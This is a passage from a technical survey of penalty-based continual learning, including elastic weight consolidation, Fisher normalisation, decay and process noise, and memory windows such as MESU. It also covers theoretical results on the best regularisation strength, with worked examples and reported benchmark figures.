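This answers the criticism that the empirical Fisher measures curvature badly, but it also exposes a weakness. If the model fits an example almost perfectly, small changes in its output barely affect the loss, so the example adds almost nothing to the penalty. Later training can still change the output enough to make the prediction wrong.

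Improved EWC therefore limits the movement of the model's output instead. Many different outputs can give an example the same loss, and together they form a level set. The new penalty measures how far the output moves away from this set. Let r_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. To first order, the distance from the level set is the change in the loss divided by the length of r_i. Each example's contribution to the matrix therefore becomes

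g_i² / (|r_i|² + τ)

The small constant τ prevents division by zero. In the two-class model, r_i has size 1 − p and g_i has size (1 − p)x, so without τ the contribution is x², whatever the model's confidence:

| Importance measure | Example at 0.99 | Example at 0.7 | Uncertain ÷ confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 900 |
| True Fisher | 0.0099 | 0.21 | 21 |
| Reversed logits | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
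| Level-set normalisation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wiest sets τ to 1% of the median |r_i|². If the median example has a prediction of 0.9, τ is 0.0001, and an example at 0.99 counts half as much as it would without τ. The weight of examples that the model fits even better still falls toward zero.

Wiest compared the normalisation with the empirical Fisher by training a large pretrained image model on ImageNet-R in ten tasks. Wiest rescaled both methods' importances to an average of one, so a difference in overall scale cannot explain the result, and chose each method's λ using separate validation data. Averaged over ten orderings of the classes, final accuracy was 66.2% with the normalisation and 64.2% with the empirical Fisher, a gain of 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). The Fisher information with labels drawn from the model reached 64.8%.

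Both methods did best at λ = 1, the largest of the five values tested, so either might have improved with a stronger penalty, and the gap between them at their best settings could be larger or smaller. Relative weights account for only a small part of the remaining problem, since training on all the tasks together gave 82.0%, nearly 16 points more than the better penalty. On a sequence of language tasks, the two methods performed about equally well.

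The normalised version's advantage over EWC was larger when the old data contained mistakes. After Wiest gave a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training images random wrong labels, EWC's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 27.7%, while the normalised version's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 53.2%.

If the penalty does not represent curvature, λ = 1 has no special status. Bayes' rule sets the relative weight of the old and new losses, but a squared change in loss or output has different units from a loss, and the derivation does not say how to weigh one against the other. The derivation also leaves open what to preserve. Penalising squared changes, for instance, discourages improvements on old examples as much as deterioration. The two interpretations do agree in the important case of a model that predicts a single number and trains on squared errors, where the normalised matrix without τ equals the true Fisher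 information up to a constant factor.

### When the loss is not a parabola

Even with the exact curvature, the Gaussian describes the old loss well only near its centre. In the earlier two-class logistic model, a single example with x = 1 predicted at 0.99 corresponds to a weight of about 4.6. Moving the weight down to 0 changes the prediction to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.68, but the Gaussian's quadratic approximation gives a rise of only 0.10. Moving the weight up by the same distance lowers the loss by 0.01, but the approximation again gives a rise of 0.10. Setting λ = 6.5 makes the penalty for the downward move match the actual rise in loss, but it imposes the same penalty on the upward move, which lowers the loss.

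The old loss can also have several minima, and a Gaussian covers only one of them. Suppose the old loss is θ²(θ − 4)²/8, which is zero at both θ = 0 and θ = 4 and has a curvature of 4 at each. The learner has stored the minimum at 0. The new task's loss is ½(θ − 4)², so θ = 4 minimizes both losses. With λ = 1, the penalty stops the weight at 0.8, where the old loss is 0.82 and the new loss is 5.12. A λ close to zero would let the weight reach the second minimum, but it would also remove the protection from every other weight.

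Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) tested whether a richer distribution solves this problem in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws many weight settings from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle over the loss surface. Given enough time, it samples from the true posterior, however irregular the posterior's shape. But samples alone can't serve as the next task's prior, because the next round of sampling needs a density that it can evaluate and differentiate at any point. The team therefore fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and used that as the prior.

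The experiment used five tasks of telling circles from squares on a plane, and a network with ten hidden units. When the sampler had the data from all five tasks at once, the network classified every test point correctly, so suitable weights exist. When the sampler received the tasks one at a time, the network forgot the earlier ones. Variational learning with a simple Gaussian and a separate output layer for each task did clearly better. Kessler and colleagues concluded that the separate layers, not the stored posterior, had preserved performance on the earlier tasks.

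The researchers attribute the failure to the density passed from one task to the next. The sampling had converged, and weights drawn from the fitted mixture solved the current task as well as the original samples did. But the mixture left out parts of the posterior that the next task needed. λ can't restore these parts, because it rescales the stored log-density, which contains no record of them. The experiment does not rule out a better way to fit the density. The team tried normalizing flows, a more flexible type of density model, but these caused numerical problems during sampling.

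### Exact updating and what it guarantees

*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proved that exact Bayesian updating does not forget, but it defined forgetting as inconsistency in a learner's predictions, not as lost accuracy on old tasks. If a learner trains on data generated from its own predictions, it gets no new information, so its predictions, averaged over all the data it might have generated, should stay the same. Any change in that average counts as forgetting.

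For example, a learner believes with 80% probability that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and with 20% probability that it lands heads 10% of the time. It therefore expects heads with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Bayes' rule raises its belief in the first possibility to 97.3% after heads and lowers it to 30.8% after tails. The average, weighted by how often the learner expects each outcome, is

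0.74 × 97.3% + 0.26 × 30.8% = 80%

In general, averaging the posterior over the data gives back the prior. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the data, and averaging multiplies by the same probability, so the two cancel.

The proof rests on five assumptions. The probability of the data, averaged over the posterior, must exist and be finite. The learner must update its posterior exactly by Bayes' rule, and its predictions must average over all weight settings in proportion to that posterior. Its predictions may depend on earlier states only through its current state. The last is a technical condition that lets the proof change the order of integration.

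Sanati and colleagues point out that the Laplace approximation violates the assumption of exact updates. The mixture in Kessler and colleagues' experiment violates it too. In a linear regression with four data points, the order in which the points arrived changed the result for a learner restricted to a Gaussian with independent weights, but not for an exact learner.

A multiplier other than 1 also violates this assumption, even if the stored posterior is perfect. Tempering the coin learner's prior with λ = 2 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which turns 80% into 94.1%. After the same update, its average belief in the first possibility is 90.1% instead of 80%, although no evidence supports the increase. A strong penalty may protect accuracy on old tasks, but it erases some of the learner's earlier uncertainty, which is also a form of forgetting.

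The theorem does not guarantee accuracy. Kessler and colleagues give an example in which exact updating leads to poor performance on an old task. A model that consists of a single number is trained on 110 observations centred on −1 and then 110 centred on 1. Its estimate ends near 0, which is wrong for both tasks. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, it ends near 0.8. Multiplying the first task's precision by λ = 10 corrects this imbalance and brings the estimate back to 0, but no λ can make one number equal to both −1 and 1. Fitting both tasks requires a different model, such as one that stores a separate value for each task.

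### The route taken during training

The penalty determines where training should end, but gradient descent can cause forgetting along the way or stop at the wrong point. *Natural continual learning* (Kao, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) showed this with two-dimensional problems where the stored posterior was exact. In one problem, the weights reached the right end point, but they took a detour on which the model temporarily forgot the first task. In another, the new task's loss had more than one minimum, and training settled at a point where the model had permanently forgotten the first task.

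A detour of this kind needs only two weights. Let the old loss be

½(θ₁ − θ₂)² + 0.005(θ₁² + θ₂²)

so that the old task requires the weights to be nearly equal but hardly restricts their common value. The new task depends only on the first weight and has the loss 4.5(θ₁ − 1)². With λ = 1 and the exact old loss as the penalty, the best end point has both weights close to 1 and an old loss of about 0.01. Gradient descent from zero moves the first weight quickly, since only that weight affects the new task. The second weight lags behind, and the old loss climbs to about 0.25 before the second weight catches up. If training stops early, the model keeps much of that damage.

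Natural Continual Learning, the method that Kao and colleagues propose, uses the stored precision to shape each step as well as the end point. It looks for the step that most reduces the penalised loss, but measures the length of a step by how much it matters to the old tasks. A step δ may not exceed a fixed size r²:

½ δᵀ Λ δ ≤ r²

Directions with a high precision use up this allowance quickly, and flat directions use up very little. Solving for the best step gives the update

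new **θ** = **θ** − γ [ Λ⁻¹ × (gradient of the new task's loss) + (**θ** − **μ**) ]

where γ is a learning rate. Ordinary gradient descent uses the new task's gradient as it stands and multiplies the distance from the previous mean by Λ. Here Λ⁻¹ shrinks the new task's gradient in the stiff directions and enlarges it in the flat ones, while the pull towards the previous mean is equally strong in all directions. In the two-weight example, both weights move to 1 almost in step, and the old loss never rises much above 0.01.

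The update leaves the end point unchanged, because the expression in brackets is zero exactly where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. Earlier methods that reshape the new task's gradient but have no penalty also begin in the flat directions, but if training lasts long enough, they continue to the new task's own optimum and the model forgets the old task.

Kao and colleagues report that their method outperformed both standard weight penalties and gradient projection in feedforward and recurrent networks. Recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time, had been especially difficult for penalty methods. The two-dimensional examples suggest that an inaccurate Gaussian may not be the only reason penalties perform poorly, since ordinary training can fail even when the Gaussian is exact.

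λ is a poor tool for fixing the route. Raising it shortens a detour only by keeping the weights closer to their old values, which also moves the end point away from the new task's optimum. Natural Continual Learning has a weakness of its own: it relies on the ratios within Λ for both the route and the end point. If the Fisher information underrates a weight, the method protects that weight too little and also moves it faster.

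### A problem where every strength failed

The experiments with real and AI-generated images in *CLOFAI* show how hard it can be to tell these errors apart. Each of the five tasks uses a different image generator. These are the average accuracies over all five tasks at the end of training, and the accuracies on three of the tasks right after the classifier learned them:

| Method | Final average | Task 2 when new | Task 3 when new | Task 4 when new |
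|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 61.0% | 79.9% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| EWC, λ = 100,000 | 61.7% | 79.0% | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| EWC, λ = 100 million | 61.6% | 68.8% | 61.3% | 66.4% |

Making the penalty a thousand times stronger lowered scores on these tasks by 7 to 10 percentage points when the tasks were new, and it did not improve the final average. William Doherty, Anton Lee and Heitor Murilo Gomes, who built the benchmark, suggest that the same weights are highly important for every task, so a weak penalty lets each new task overwrite them and a strong one blocks new learning.

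As evidence, they list the ten weights with the highest Fisher information after the first task. During the second task, five of these changed by more than 40% and the other five by less than 9%. This fits their explanation but supports it only weakly, because they give no comparison with unimportant weights, and a small weight can change by a large percentage without moving far.

Conflict between the tasks probably causes some of these errors. After plain training on the fourth task, accuracy on the first fell to 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that some image features indicate a generated picture in one task and a real one in the other. But the conflict is only partial. A classifier trained on all five tasks together averaged 72.8%, so there are weights that work considerably better across the tasks than those EWC found.

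The Fisher information may also have underestimated how much the weights mattered to the first task. The classifier reached 99.75% accuracy on that task, so it was probably very confident about most of the images, and confident examples add almost nothing to the Fisher information. The first task would then have had little protection compared with the harder ones at any λ.

Two other methods the team tested stored 500 images from each old task and reused them in later training. They reached final averages of 67.1% and 67.7%, about 6 points above EWC. Stored images let a program measure the loss on old tasks at the current weights, however far the weights have moved, whereas EWC has only the parabola it fitted at the old weights.

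## Long task sequences: growing rigidity and ways to release it

Even an accurate Gaussian becomes harder to move with every task, because Bayes' rule adds each task's curvature to the precision and never takes any away. Suppose one weight starts with a flat prior and every task has curvature 1. When training on task t begins, the stored precision is t − 1. The new loss has curvature 1, so the weight moves 1/t of the way to the new optimum. It moves half the way on the second task and a hundredth of the way on the hundredth.

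No constant multiplier prevents this growing rigidity. If λ scales each old task's curvature once, the weight moves 1/(1 + λ(t − 1)) of the way to the new task's optimum on task t. With λ = 0.1, it moves only 9% of the way on task 100, but 91% of the way on task 2, which leaves the first task almost unprotected.

### When growing precision is correct

Moving the weight 1/t of the way towards the new task's optimum each time makes it the average of all the optima so far. This is the right estimate if the tasks are noisy measurements of one unchanging value, because the hundredth measurement is a hundredth of the evidence. It is also right if the tasks differ but matter equally, because the average minimises the sum of their losses.

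Averaging all the task optima equally is wrong if the true value drifts, as when a camera ages or a user's habits change, because the old optima reflect conditions that no longer exist. The table compares Bayes' rule with two ways of releasing old constraints, a decay factor γ and added noise of variance q. Each task's optimum equals the true value plus an independent error of variance 1. In the last column, the true value also takes a random step of variance 0.1 between tasks.

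| Rule | Precision after 10 tasks | Precision after 100 tasks | Squared error at task 100, fixed truth | Squared error at task 100, drifting truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 3.29 |
| γ = 0.9 | 6.51 | 10.00 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| q = 0.1 | 3.69 | 3.70 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

Releasing constraints discards useful evidence when the truth is fixed, but greatly reduces the error when it drifts. The noise rule does best in the last column because its q matches the actual drift.

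### Decaying the old precision

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, introduced the decay factor as part of online EWC. Before each new task, the method multiplies the old precision by γ, a number below 1:

Λ_new = γΛ_old + H_new

The penalty during training uses γΛ_old, so γ acts like a λ below 1 whose effect carries over to later tasks. If each task adds curvature 1, the precision settles where p = γp + 1, which gives p = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 for γ = 0.9. At this γ, each task's contribution shrinks by 10% with every later task, and 35% of it remains after ten more tasks.

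Schwarz and colleagues introduced γ because tasks can return. Without it, a learner that trains on the same task five times would count that task's data five times. Online EWC keeps no separate record of each task, so it cannot remove the earlier counts and gradually down-weights all old contributions. They also wanted the network to forget old tasks gradually, since its capacity is fixed and new tasks need room.

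They tested this on 50 alphabets of handwritten characters, which the network learned in the same order five times. They chose the settings, including γ = 0.95, to maximise accuracy after the fifth pass. By the time an alphabet returned, only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its earlier contribution remained. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% after the first pass to 79.2% after the fifth. With EWC using a separate, undecayed penalty for each task, it rose from 67.3% to 76.0%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of γ, because the two methods also centre their penalties differently.

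A second experiment measured how well a network learned a new Atari game after training on one to five others. The scores are percentages of what a network trained only on the new game achieved:

| Method | After 1 game | After 3 games | After 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 117 | 117 | 98 |
| EWC | 55 | 53 | 54 |
| Online EWC | 53 | 49 | 57 |

The scores show that the network was constrained too much. Schwarz and colleagues attributed this to accumulating penalties, but a penalty that was too strong from the start explains the scores better, because the shortfall was as large after one game as after five. On a set of similar mazes, online EWC learned the last maze faster because it had trained on the earlier ones, so a strong penalty does little harm when the new task needs nearly the same weights.

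The full Progress & Compress method lets a second network learn each game without a penalty, then trains the protected network to imitate it. When the second network started from scratch for each game, it scored 128% after five games. The protected network still has to learn every game under the penalty, so it needs a way to release old constraints.

Programs differ in where they apply γ. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) applies it only when updating the stored Fisher information, and warns that applying it again in the penalty would discount earlier tasks twice. For the third task, the two versions give penalties of γF_1 + F_2 and γ²F_1 + γF_2. The second is γ times the first, so the tasks keep the same relative weights and a slightly larger λ removes the difference. The paper's experiments use γ = 1, which keeps every old contribution in full.

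### Adding uncertainty between tasks

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Weight-Space Laplace-Gaussian Filtering and Smoothing for Sequential Deep Learning*, model the drift directly. They assume that the best weights take a random step between tasks, with covariance Q, called the process noise. The method is a relative of the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Before each task, it adds Q to the Gaussian's covariance and leaves the mean where it is:

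new covariance = Λ⁻¹ + Q

This step widens the Gaussian without changing the weights, so the next task can move them further. After training, the method adds the new task's curvature to the precision as usual. Setting Q = 0 gives the ordinary online Laplace approximation, which therefore assumes that the best weights never change.

For one weight with precision p and noise variance q, the variance 1/p becomes 1/p + q, and the precision falls to p/(1 + qp). A new task of curvature 1 then adds 1, so the precision settles where

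p = 1 + p/(1 + qp)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + qp and cancelling p gives qp² − qp − 1 = 0. The positive solution is

p = ½ (1 + √(1 + 4/q))

For q = 0.1, this is ½(1 + 6.40) = 3.70, so each new task moves the weight 27% of the way to that task's optimum.

For this weight alone, a decay factor of 0.73 would settle at the same precision. The two rules differ once weights have different curvatures. If each task has curvature h, decay settles at h/(1 − γ) and noise at ½h(1 + √(1 + 4/(qh))). Dividing by h gives the number of tasks' worth of curvature that the Gaussian retains:

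| Curvature per task | Precision, γ = 0.9 | Tasks' worth | Precision, q = 0.1 | Tasks' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 109 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.70 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.32 | 32 |

Decay loosens all directions by the same proportion. Equal noise on all weights loosens stiff directions much more than flat ones, because the same random step is larger relative to a narrow Gaussian. Just after the method adds noise of variance 0.1, no precision can exceed 1/0.1 = 10, however many tasks supported it. Equal noise therefore erases the old tasks' most important constraints first, which is appropriate only if those weights have become outdated. Noise proportional to the existing covariance, Q = (1/γ − 1)Λ⁻¹, reproduces the decay factor exactly.

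The effect of noise also depends on whether a program sums or averages its losses. Averaging over 60,000 examples makes the stored precisions so small that the same q hardly reduces them. The decay factor is a ratio, so it works the same way under either convention.

Q's advantage is that it can differ between weights. Sliwa and colleagues built five tasks from one hospital's microscope images of healthy and cancerous cells, making the images brighter in each successive task. Changes in brightness should mainly affect the lowest layer of an image network, so they added noise only there. A penalty without noise raised average accuracy across the tasks but lowered accuracy on the newest one. Adding noise improved accuracy on the newest task and kept the average about the same. However, they had created the drift themselves and knew which layer to loosen. They note that Q can be hard to set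 in practice and that their method may be infeasible for models with millions of parameters.

The same model of drift can also improve old weights after later training. If the learner keeps a copy of the weights for each task, a backward pass called smoothing corrects each copy using the next one. For a single weight, a fraction 1/(1 + qp) of a later correction passes back, or 73% at q = 0.1 and p = 3.70. In a version of the cell experiment with less data per task, smoothing raised accuracy on the first task from 61% to 70% without using any old images.

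In *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning*, Henning, Cervera and colleagues (2021) go further and give each task its own posterior, which a second network generates on request. Precision then doesn't accumulate across tasks, and no single set of weights has to suit them all. The researchers report almost no forgetting, but the system has to work out which task an input belongs to when it makes a prediction, and this was the main limit on its accuracy.

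### Keeping a limited window of memory

*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart et al., 2025) presents Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU), a method that aims for a posterior reflecting only the last N datasets. An exact update would multiply the posterior by the likelihood of the newest dataset and divide by the likelihood of the one leaving this window, but the learner no longer has the departing data. MESU instead assumes that all datasets in the window contributed equally, and removes 1/N of everything the data have added to the Gaussian. A dataset can be as small as one image, so the method needs no information about where tasks begin and end.

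MESU stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight. Let ℓ be the loss on the current data, averaged over weights drawn from the Gaussian, and let μ_0 and σ_0 describe the initial prior. Each step makes two changes:

change in μ = −σ² (∂ℓ/∂μ) + σ²(μ_0 − μ) / (Nσ_0²)

change in σ = −½σ² (∂ℓ/∂σ) + σ(σ_0² − σ²) / (2Nσ_0²)

The first term in each line fits the weights to the new data. In the line for μ, the variance σ² acts as a learning rate, so uncertain weights change quickly and well-determined ones slowly. The second term pulls each weight's distribution back towards the prior, more strongly when N is smaller.

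The rule is easier to compare with the others when written for the precision p = 1/σ². Let p_0 be the prior's precision and h the curvature of the loss on one dataset. For small steps, the change in σ then amounts to

change in p ≈ h − (p − p_0)/N

The precision settles at p_0 + Nh, which is 6 for a window of five datasets when h and p_0 are both 1. Apart from how it treats the prior, the window is equivalent to a decay factor of 1 − 1/N, so datasets fade gradually. With N = 5, a dataset's contribution falls to about 33% of its original size after five more datasets. If N is infinite, nothing fades and the precision grows in proportion to the amount of data.

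The main test was a sequence of 200 shuffled-digit tasks. The network had 50 hidden units and saw each image once. N was 300,000 images, which is equivalent to five tasks. After the last task, accuracy on the five most recent tasks averaged 91.3% for MESU, 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for Synaptic Intelligence.

The gap between MESU and online EWC is not evidence about growing precision, because online EWC's precision had almost no room to grow. Bonnet and colleagues report in their preprint that they ran it with γ = 0.2, tuned on the first ten tasks, and at that setting its precision settles at 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 tasks' worth. FOO-VB Diagonal is a more informative comparison. It is an earlier method that matches MESU with an infinite window when the updates are small. Its accuracy on the five most recent tasks fell below 70%, while MESU's stayed near 90% throughout the sequence.

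FOO-VB Diagonal nevertheless had the higher average accuracy over all 200 tasks. The window improves accuracy on recent tasks but lowers it on older ones, so whether it helps depends on whether the old tasks still matter. The best window length also depends on the network's width. Narrow networks did best on recent tasks with a window of about five tasks, while a wider one benefited from 20 or more.

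Precision can also grow too much when the data stays the same, if the learner counts the same examples repeatedly. Bonnet and colleagues trained networks on the same digits for 1,000 passes. With FOO-VB Diagonal, the Gaussians became so narrow that the network's uncertainty no longer separated familiar digits from unfamiliar images. With MESU, the Gaussians stayed wide enough for the uncertainty to separate the two.

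### Binary weights that stop changing

A similar problem affects networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, which suit small devices because they need little memory and arithmetic. A Gaussian doesn't fit a weight with only two possible values, so a Bayesian version stores a number s for each weight and gives +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2s)). Evidence for +1 raises s, and evidence for −1 lowers it. Both values are equally likely at s = 0, but at s = 3 the probability of +1 is already 99.75%, and the weight will almost never change sign.

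Cottart, Ballet and colleagues (2026), in *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, call this posterior saturation. Their method, BiMU, applies the idea of a memory window to binary weights. At each step it balances the loss on the new data against the divergence from the previous distribution, with weight 1 − 1/N, and the divergence from the initial prior, with weight 1/N. They trained networks with 100 hidden units on 1,000 shuffled-digit tasks, showing each image once:

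| Method | Type of weights | Accuracy on the last five of 1,000 tasks | Accuracy on one task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiMU | Binary | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| BayesBiNN (no forgetting) | Binary | 41.1% | 93.2% |
| MESU | Real-valued | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| Online EWC | Real-valued | 81.8% | 96.1% |
| Plain training | Real-valued | 66.6% | 96.0% |

BayesBiNN learned a single task almost as well as BiMU, so the long sequence must have caused its collapse. BayesBiNN's lack of forgetting explains only part of the gap. In a shorter test with 100 tasks, Cottart and colleagues set N so high that BiMU also forgot very little, yet BiMU reached 83.7% against 67.9% for BayesBiNN. They attribute the remaining advantage to BiMU's step size, which depends on how certain each weight is.

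BiMU's pull towards the prior weakens as a weight becomes more certain, whereas the effect of process noise grows. BiMU can therefore keep a weight from saturating, but it does little for one that has already saturated.

### Does learning slow down exponentially?

A share of 1/t falls fairly slowly, but Kim (2026) argues in *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* that the time needed to reach a qualitatively different solution grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

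Kim represents the whole network by a single number s with the energy (s² − 1)². This function has two minima, at −1 and 1, and a barrier of height 1 between them. Random noise in training, of strength T, occasionally pushes s across. Kramers' formula, from statistical physics, gives the approximate rate of crossing:

rate ≈ 0.9 × exp(−barrier height / T)

Kim assumes that each task raises the barrier by λF̄/2, where F̄ is the average Fisher information. Each task therefore multiplies the rate by the same factor, which is exp(−0.05/0.22) = 0.80 with Kim's values of λF̄ = 0.10 and T = 0.22. Ten further tasks cut the rate by about 90%.

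Kim reports that simulations confirm the formula, but the simulated barrier grows twice as fast as the formula's. The simulation multiplies the whole energy function by 1 + λF̄(n − 1) for task n, which raises the barrier by λF̄ per task instead of λF̄/2. After ten further tasks, the exponential factor has fallen to about 1%, but the steeper function also doubles the constant in front, so the predicted rate is about 2% of the original. As printed, the formula and the simulation both give a roughly exponential fall, but their rates differ by a factor of about five after those ten tasks.

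The simulation also leaves out an important effect of the penalty. Multiplying the energy keeps both minima at zero, whereas an EWC penalty centred on the old solution raises the energy of the new one. Let c be the penalty's total precision. Centred on −1, it adds ½c(s + 1)², which is ½c at the top of the barrier and 2c at s = 1. The slope of the total energy is

(s + 1)(4s² − 4s + c)

When c exceeds 1, the second factor has no real roots, so only the old minimum remains. If c grows by 0.10 per task, the second solution disappears after ten further tasks. An escape rate is then no longer meaningful, because there is no other minimum to escape to. In this model, a decay factor of 0.9 would keep c at or below 0.9, and the second solution would survive.

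Several other assumptions limit the result. The barrier grows linearly only if the tasks' Fisher information is independent and of similar size. If the new loss and the penalty are both parabolas, there is no barrier, as Kim acknowledges, and the 1/t rule applies. In many dimensions, the barrier's growth depends on the curvature along the escape route, so the barrier can stay low along flat directions. Kim tested no neural network, but others could test the theory's prediction that the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy on a new task grows exponentially with the number of earlier tasks. Kim suggests lowering λ as tasks accumulate or increasing training noise in proportion to the barrier.

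### Losing plasticity without a penalty

Networks can also lose the ability to learn when nothing protects their old weights. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained a network on 2,000 tasks, each to tell two classes of photographs apart. They initialised the network once, reset only its output weights between tasks, and did not penalise changes to old weights. Accuracy on the newest task fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. The decline appeared with many architectures and training settings.

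This network had no stored Gaussian, so growing precision cannot explain the decline, and lowering λ or decaying old precision could not have prevented it. The cause is the state of the weights after long training. Dohare and colleagues found that ordinary L2 regularisation eased the problem substantially, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. They also proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units and appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely.

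EWC would not help in the same way as L2 regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero. EWC pulls them towards their previous values, which may have made the network hard to train in the first place. MESU pulls the weights partly towards their previous values and partly towards zero, the mean of the prior it returns to. Its advantage over FOO-VB Diagonal on long sequences may therefore come partly from keeping the weights small, as well as from limiting the precision.

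Training three networks on the same new task can separate the two kinds of rigidity. One starts fresh, one continues from the old weights with λ = 0, and one continues from the old weights with the penalty. The gap between the first two measures the plasticity lost without a penalty, and the gap between the last two measures how much the penalty reduces learning. In the Atari experiment, the three networks scored 100%, 98% and 57% respectively after five games, so the penalty accounted for almost all of the shortfall. In Dohare and colleagues' experiment, the entire decline occurred without a penalty.

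## What theory says about the best strength

For a linear model, the best penalty strength can be calculated instead of found by search. The model predicts xᵀw for an input x, where w is its vector of weights. Task t supplies a matrix X_t with one example per row and a vector y_t of labels. The learner takes the tasks in turn and chooses w_t to minimise

‖X_t w − y_t‖² + λ‖w − w_{t−1}‖²

The penalty is isotropic, so the learner stores its previous weights but no curvature information. Papers scale the two terms differently, so values of λ are comparable only within one paper.

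### Two tasks with noisy labels

Li and colleagues fit two tasks in sequence, with n examples each, and apply a penalty only when fitting the second. Both tasks have the same true weights, and the label noise has variance 1. A larger penalty strength λ reduces forgetting but increases the shortfall on the new task.

In one of their examples, two directions matter. With n = 1,000, the average squared input in the first direction is 1 for the old task but only 0.001 for the new one, so the new data give a poor estimate in this direction, with an error variance of 1. Without a penalty, the learner replaces a good old estimate with this poor one, and the old task's squared error rises by about 1. More data would not help, because in this example the new task's inputs in that direction weaken as n grows.

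In the second direction, the old task has no inputs and the new task's average squared input is 0.01. The learner starts at 0 and should reach 1. With λ = 0.01, it moves only 9% of the way to the noisy new estimate in the first direction and half the way in the second. Forgetting falls from about 1 to 0.008, while the shortfall on the new task rises only from 0.002 to 0.003. Stopping halfway in the second direction adds little to the shortfall because the new task's inputs there are small.

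### Many tasks without noise

A model can forget even when the data has no noise. If the tasks' inputs point in different but overlapping directions, fitting one task exactly can worsen the fit on another, even when a single set of weights solves them all. In *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) studied this case for tasks that arrive in random order and bounded the expected loss over the whole collection after training on k tasks, for the worst possible data.

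The proof treats each penalised task as one step of gradient descent. For a single weight with curvature h, solving the task moves the weight h/(h + λ) of the way to the task's optimum, and a gradient step of a suitable size would do the same. A sequence of tasks in random order therefore behaves like stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step on one random piece of data. A larger λ corresponds to a smaller step, so existing theory about step sizes also applies to penalty strengths.

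Let R be the largest factor by which any task's data matrix can stretch a vector. In units of R² times the squared distance from the starting weights to the solution, the bounds are

| Strength at task t | Bound after k tasks | k = 20 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, R²(ln k − 1) | 5 ln k / k | 0.75 | 0.035 |
| Increasing, 4.33 R² (k + 1)/(k − t + 2) | 20/(k + 1) | 0.95 | 0.020 |

For 1,000 tasks, the increasing strength starts at 4.3R², doubles by the halfway point and ends near 2,170R², with most of the increase at the very end. The bound for the increasing strength shrinks as 1/k, and no method can guarantee a faster rate. Below about 50 tasks, though, the fixed strength has the smaller bound.

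The best earlier bound, for training without any penalty, shrinks only as 1/k^¼. A better analysis might lower that bound, so it doesn't prove that a penalty is necessary. Levinstein and colleagues leave this question open.

### Why the best strength grows with the number of tasks

Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, include label noise and let the true weights differ between tasks. The model has d weights, and each task has n ≤ d examples. The inputs are independent with variance v_x, and the label noise has variance v_z. The penalty is λd‖w − w_{t−1}‖². The loss after T tasks is the squared distance between the final weights and a task's true weights, averaged over the tasks.

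As n and d grow with the ratio α = n/d fixed, the expected loss has four parts:

- label noise, which every task adds and later tasks partly wash out
- the spread of the earlier tasks' true weights around those of the last task
- an interaction between how untypical the last task is and the changes that led up to it
- correlations between successive changes in the true weights, which can reinforce one another or cancel

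The second part is smallest when the last task's true weights lie closest to the average, so ending a sequence with a typical task helps.

The effect of λ is easiest to see if all tasks share the same true weights w* and the learner starts from zero. The loss is then

a^T ‖w*‖² + v_z c (1 − a^T)/(1 − a)

Here a is the share of the squared error that survives each task, and c is the amount by which each task's label noise adds to it. When λ is large, a ≈ 1 − 2αv_x/λ and c ≈ αv_x/λ², which gives

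loss ≈ ‖w*‖² exp(−2αv_x T/λ) + v_z/(2λ)

The first term is what the learner has not yet learned, and it grows with λ. The second is noise from recent tasks, and it shrinks with λ because a stiffer learner averages over more of them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ = 2αv_x T / ln(4αv_x T ‖w*‖² / v_z)

This is the theorem's formula for a single set of true weights. If each task's true weights are drawn independently around a common mean w*, v_z becomes v_z + v_x(1 + α)V, where V is the total variance of the draws. In both cases, the best fixed strength grows as T/ln T. The logarithm appears because the unlearned part shrinks exponentially with T/λ, so it falls below the noise once T/λ is about as large as ln T.

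Without noise or variation in the true weights, the best λ in this model goes to zero. Levinstein and colleagues recommend a positive λ for noiseless tasks because they guard against worst-case data, whereas Karpel and colleagues average over random inputs. When the true weights vary, any λ that stays fixed as T grows eventually makes the loss rise with each further task.

### From ten tasks to a thousand

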